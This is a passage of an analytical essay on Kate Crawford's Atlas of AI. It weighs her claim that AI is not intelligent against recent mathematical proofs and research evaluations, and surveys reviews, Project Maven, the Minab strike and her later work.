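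The claim that AI is "not intelligent" is false if it means that AI can't do demanding intellectual work. Crawford's sentence on page 8 is more careful, but many people who saw only the headline would have read the claim that way. The Riemann proof also passes the test that Hans failed. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the computer gives none of the cues from posture and breathing that Hans relied on. The day after the proof's release, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

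AI's performance on everyday research is less impressive. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

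These results are compatible with the proofs. A model can use a proof checker to find a wrong step immediately, but it has no comparable tool for finding which result in a large set of data matters most. Epoch's results therefore support the narrower claim that current models are weak at some kinds of judgement. They don't support the headline, because many intelligent people would also fall short of a research group's standard for its staff.

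### Performance or embodiment

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". Chen and colleagues ask for comparisons that aren't biased towards humans. Crawford made much the same complaint in defence of Clever Hans, and it is hard to see why it should apply to a horse but not to a computer. The proofs of October and November, which came after the *Nature* article, strengthen its case.

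The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest rejects this kind of comparison in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), arguing that giving machines and people the same psychological tests assumes the two are comparable, which is the point in dispute. Guest instead defines AI as a relationship in which a device appears to take over some human mental work. An abacus can qualify, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the people who knocked on windows to wake workers. On this definition, a machine's test scores don't establish whether it has a mind.

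Intelligence can be defined by performance, meaning what a system can do, or by embodiment, meaning what kind of thing it is. The Riemann proof is strong evidence for intelligence under the first definition, and the lack of a living body is strong evidence against it under the second. Each fact is almost irrelevant under the other definition, so both sides can accept all the facts and still disagree, and more results of either sort won't change that. The choice of definition depends partly on what someone needs to decide. Performance matters for checking a proof, but someone deciding whether to let software judge job applicants might reasonably care that it has never had a job.

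Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate text and match photographs, and grouping them together creates the illusion of one thing that can learn to do anything. Bender also considers human "intelligence" an ill-defined idea with roots in race science, and she declines to define "artificial intelligence".

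Crawford's description of separate, purpose-built systems fits AlphaGo and the ImageNet classifiers well. It fits the newest models less well, since Epoch could give the same six models a range of research tasks. But Bender is right that people use "AI" for very different things, which is a problem for Crawford's slogan as much as for the industry's advertising. Much of Crawford's evidence concerns image classifiers and hiring software, so it can't establish whether Claude is intelligent.

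## Power, reviews and later use of the claim

Crawford objects to the term "artificial intelligence" for political as well as scientific reasons. In *AI as extraction*, the sociologist David Beer quotes her remark that how people define AI "shapes what can be seen and contested". Crawford would rather people asked who owns AI and who is harmed by it, but those who picture it as a clever machine will naturally ask how clever it is.

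### Who gains from AI

Crawford argues that AI mostly strengthens people and institutions that were already powerful. In the chapter on mining, she says that mine owners have only ever made money because other people, some not yet born, bear the damage. She sees the same pattern in San Francisco, where the five biggest technology companies have offices and homeless people live in tents a short walk from the start-ups. She also quotes Georgius Agricola, the sixteenth-century authority on metals, as observing that mining does more harm than its metals are worth. He is a poor source for this claim, because in *De re metallica* he attributes it to mining's critics and then argues against it.

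The profits from AI are private, although the American government paid for much of the early research during the Cold War. Jansen and Pooley quote Crawford's description of the field as "relentlessly privatized". Federico Cugurullo of Trinity College Dublin, reviewing the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, stresses the military side of that history. He reads Crawford as arguing that most AI systems descend from ones meant to find and eliminate threats, and that the same punitive logic has spread to schools, workplaces and hospitals.

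David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of religion and technology, explains in AI and Faith's *Review of Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI* that surveillance can also reinforce itself. When police use software from the data-analysis company Palantir to choose whom to watch, those people end up in more police databases, and the police then watch them more. In principle, this could happen to someone who had done nothing wrong.

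All this suggests that powerful institutions gain from AI, but it doesn't show that nobody else does. HASTAC Commons' *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a doctoral student's review of the book's chapter on power, says it makes sense to use AI to cope with a growing load of information. The reviewer also expects that AI could improve some lives, however unequally. Crawford could accept this, because a tool may help its users and still make its owner more powerful. But then we can't use a general thesis about power to judge whether a particular system does more good than harm.

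### Project Maven

Crawford's main example of ties between companies and the state is Project Maven. The US Defense Department set it up in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage, and Google took on some of the work. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter. In 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

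Crawford calls arrangements of this kind a "devil's bargain", in which states come to rely on companies they can't control. Kalman thinks states may not know how to use the tools they receive, while the companies start to act for the state without clear liability. Cugurullo goes further and reads the book as describing a technology that has got out of control. That reading is hard to reconcile with page 214, where Crawford criticises views that locate power "solely within the technology itself", or with Project Maven, in which officials placed the contract, executives signed it and employees fought it.

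Later events have mostly supported her distrust of ethics principles and these partnerships. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Maven is now a Palantir system. It helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the Iran war, which began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

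Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). This is a good example of the gap in liability that worries Kalman, whatever the Pentagon eventually finds.

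The same history gives less reason for optimism about protest as a remedy, because Google's employees got what they asked for and the programme continued with another contractor.

### Refusal and reform by law

Crawford ends the book by calling for a "renewed politics of refusal". She wants people to ask what a system is for, and whether anyone should build it, before they ask how well it works. On page 227 she rejects the idea that tools which serve "capital, militaries, and police" are equally fit to transform schools and hospitals. She is also doubtful about plans to put AI under democratic control, and quotes the poet Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house".

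Jansen and Pooley compare this with *New Laws of Robotics* by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who wants to use law and expertise to keep AI under human control. Pasquale's four rules are that AI should complement professionals and not replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, should not intensify zero-sum arms races, and must always identify its creators, controllers and owners. He is more hopeful than Crawford about what good AI might look like, and his examples include software that helps dermatologists tell malignant moles from harmless ones. He also points out that robots are entering fields such as medicine that already have strict legal standards, so regulators wouldn't have to start from nothing.

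Jansen and Pooley call Crawford the more radical of the two, but warn against exaggerating the difference, which they attribute mainly to scope and audience. A better reason to think the two positions are close is that refusal by one company leaves the work to its competitors, so a lasting refusal usually has to become law. The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work, which exempts medical and safety uses, is both a refusal and a law. Crawford wrote an article for *Nature* on the technology, which her website lists as "Regulate emotion recognition AI", and she now sits on the Spanish prime minister's AI council.

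Crawford's suspicion of the state is still a problem for Pasquale. Governments write the laws but are also customers, and his rule against arms races would require them to restrain their own armies. The HASTAC Commons reviewer, who admires the EU's AI Act, notes that it makes exceptions for border security and law enforcement, two of the areas Crawford worries about most.

### Praise and criticism

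Most reviewers liked the book. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, called it "meticulously researched and superbly written" in *Nature*. The quotation comes from Kate Crawford's website, which presents a positive selection of reviews.

The psychologist Michael Spezio reviewed the book for *Science* in *AI empires* (2021). Scripps College, his employer, quotes him in *Michael Spezio Reviews New Book on Artificial Intelligence in Science Magazine* as saying that Crawford, by "leaving aside questions of what intelligence is", shows how AI is made. He means this as praise, and the chapters on mines and warehouses deserve it. But it fits poorly with Crawford's best-known sentence, which denies that AI is intelligent, because nobody can establish that without saying what intelligence is.

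Spezio also takes from the book the idea that AI's danger lies in what it does now and not in "a hypothetical future superintelligence". The harms Crawford describes are real, but they don't make later dangers any less likely. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 also make it harder to treat much more capable systems as a distraction.

The Society for the History of Technology gave the book its Sally Hacker Prize for 2022. The citation praises its clear writing and calls the book a model for cultural history and the social study of science. It also commends Crawford for treating AI as "a structure of power that combines infrastructure, capital and labor".

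The most critical review appeared on HASTAC Commons. The reviewer enjoyed the book's harsh tone but found its call for resistance "without much of a program, a strategy, or a point". Crawford writes that campaigns for labour, climate and data justice are strongest when they unite, but the reviewer objects that she says little about how to unite them. The reviewer's larger complaint is that the line from Lorde rules out every alternative use of AI in advance, so projects such as the Public AI Network, which works towards publicly governed systems, are never considered.

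Crawford's lack of a programme matters mainly because she dismisses other people's remedies, including ethics principles and public control, which makes it fair to ask what she would put in their place. Kalman likewise considers the book strong criticism but only a first step, and says that its individual complaints differ little from those in popular magazines. John Thornhill of the Financial Times disagrees, saying in a line on Crawford's website that she "suggests how we can best steer it towards more positive outcomes".

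Stella Fritzell of Bryn Mawr College, in a review of Crawford's book, finds the argument convincing but expects it to appeal mainly to readers who already dislike AI. People who are content with the technology have little reason to read it. This is a practical problem for a politics of refusal, which needs many people to change their minds.

Jansen and Pooley, Cugurullo, Kalman and Fritzell discuss the book's politics and style at some length, but none of them questions any of its figures, including the mistaken estimate of training emissions and the impossible number of latex trees.

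### Does the Microsoft job matter?

*Science* summed up Spezio's review as "A Microsoft researcher unpacks the power and perils of today's artificial intelligence". Like the Guardian's headline, this puts Crawford's employer first. The connection was public and also appears in the publisher's note on Crawford.

Working at Microsoft gave Crawford expert colleagues, and she co-founded a research group there on fairness and accountability in AI. Microsoft also lists her as an author of *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper with Timnit Gebru and others that came out in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021. The paper proposes that anyone who releases a dataset should document how they made it and what it is suitable for. This is a reform that engineers can adopt, and it shows that Crawford's own practice is more moderate than the end of her book.

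But the book's evidence doesn't seem to depend on inside access. An outsider could have driven to Silver Peak, toured the Amazon warehouse or looked through ImageNet's categories.

The worry that Crawford's job at Microsoft created a conflict of interest has more merit. Many of the book's most memorable corporate examples come from two of Microsoft's main competitors. The warehouse, Mechanical Turk and the biased hiring system are Amazon's, while AlphaGo, the Oregon data centre and the first Maven contract are Google's. But Crawford also criticises Microsoft's collection of face photographs and names the company among the great beneficiaries of the technology boom. Some of the imbalance has an innocent explanation, since Microsoft has no network of delivery warehouses to visit. The pattern is a reason to wonder what the book leaves out, but it is not evidence that Microsoft influenced the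 text. Readers can still check what the book does say against public sources.

Crawford may no longer work at Microsoft. The current biography on her website lists posts in California and Paris and two fellowships for 2026, but no job at Microsoft. A biography from Columbia University's Knight Institute still includes the Microsoft post, but it is probably older, because it refers to twelve translations of the book and her website refers to fourteen. Neither biography confirms that she has left or gives a departure date.

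### The interview, the book and the phrase

Baria and Cross's essay, which borrowed the phrase, is the only independent work known to cite the Observer interview.

The book was still being cited in 2026, five years after publication. That year, *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a critical study of the promises people make for AI, listed it among its references, and New Politics' *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination* recommended it as a comprehensive account. Richard Kirk, a geographer at the University of California, Los Angeles, cites Crawford alongside Pasquale in an essay for *Antipode*. Kirk argues that people make a fetish of AI when they treat it as autonomous and intelligent, because it depends on human labour that they don't see. His argument draws on both halves of her claim but relies mostly on the point about labour.

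The phrase spread mainly through the book's reviewers. Jansen and Pooley used it as their title, and Fritzell endorsed it outright. Others qualified it, as the New Yorker had done with "particularly". SHOT wrote in its citation that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent "in itself". Dignum repeated Crawford's claim in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but in her own version AI is "not only artificial". These qualifications make the claim easier to defend and suggest that sympathetic readers weren't quite comfortable with it as it stood.

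Crawford has since turned to other metaphors. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* quotes her post that "AI is in its empire era" as an example of a wider fashion for the language of empire. Its other examples include *Empire of AI* (2025) by Karen Hao, who had interviewed Crawford for MIT Technology Review. In 2025 Crawford also published an article on "AI slop", the low-quality machine-made text and pictures now common online. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* gives its title as "Eating the Future: The Metabolic Logic of AI Slop". e-flux's 2026 essay *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* takes up the metabolic idea to discuss how AI systems consume a limited stock of data, including data they generated themselves.

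### *Calculating Empires*

Crawford's largest project since the book is *Calculating Empires*, another map made with Vladan Joler. It opened at the Fondazione Prada in Milan in 2023 and won the Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. AIthropology Lab's *Power, Drawn* (2026) describes the installed version as 24 metres long and three metres high, with thousands of small drawings and texts. One half follows communication devices and computers, and the other follows systems of classification and control, from education to prisons. Crawford explains that the map begins around 1500 because printing then made global information networks possible and long-distance navigation allowed the colonisation of people much further away.

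New York's Museum of Modern Art has acquired the work and has been showing it since 27 September 2026 in *Full Disclosure*, an exhibition on information design that runs until June 2027.

The Echo map followed one product, so a critic could in principle check each link in its supply chain. The links in *Calculating Empires* are much looser. One path runs from orthopaedic devices for straightening children's bodies, through the diagnosis of hysteria in women, to companies that make money from measuring emotions. A line between two of these may suggest a good question, but it isn't evidence that one led to the other. Crawford and Joler acknowledge this when they call the map "necessarily partial, subjective".

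Crawford may publish a new book, *The Time of AI*, in 2026. The literary agency Agence Eliane Benisti has announced it, with parts on words, images, sounds, motion and systems. The agency says the book will explain how AI will change people's lives "for better and for worse", which sounds more even-handed than *Atlas of AI*. Crawford's website still calls *Atlas of AI* her latest book.
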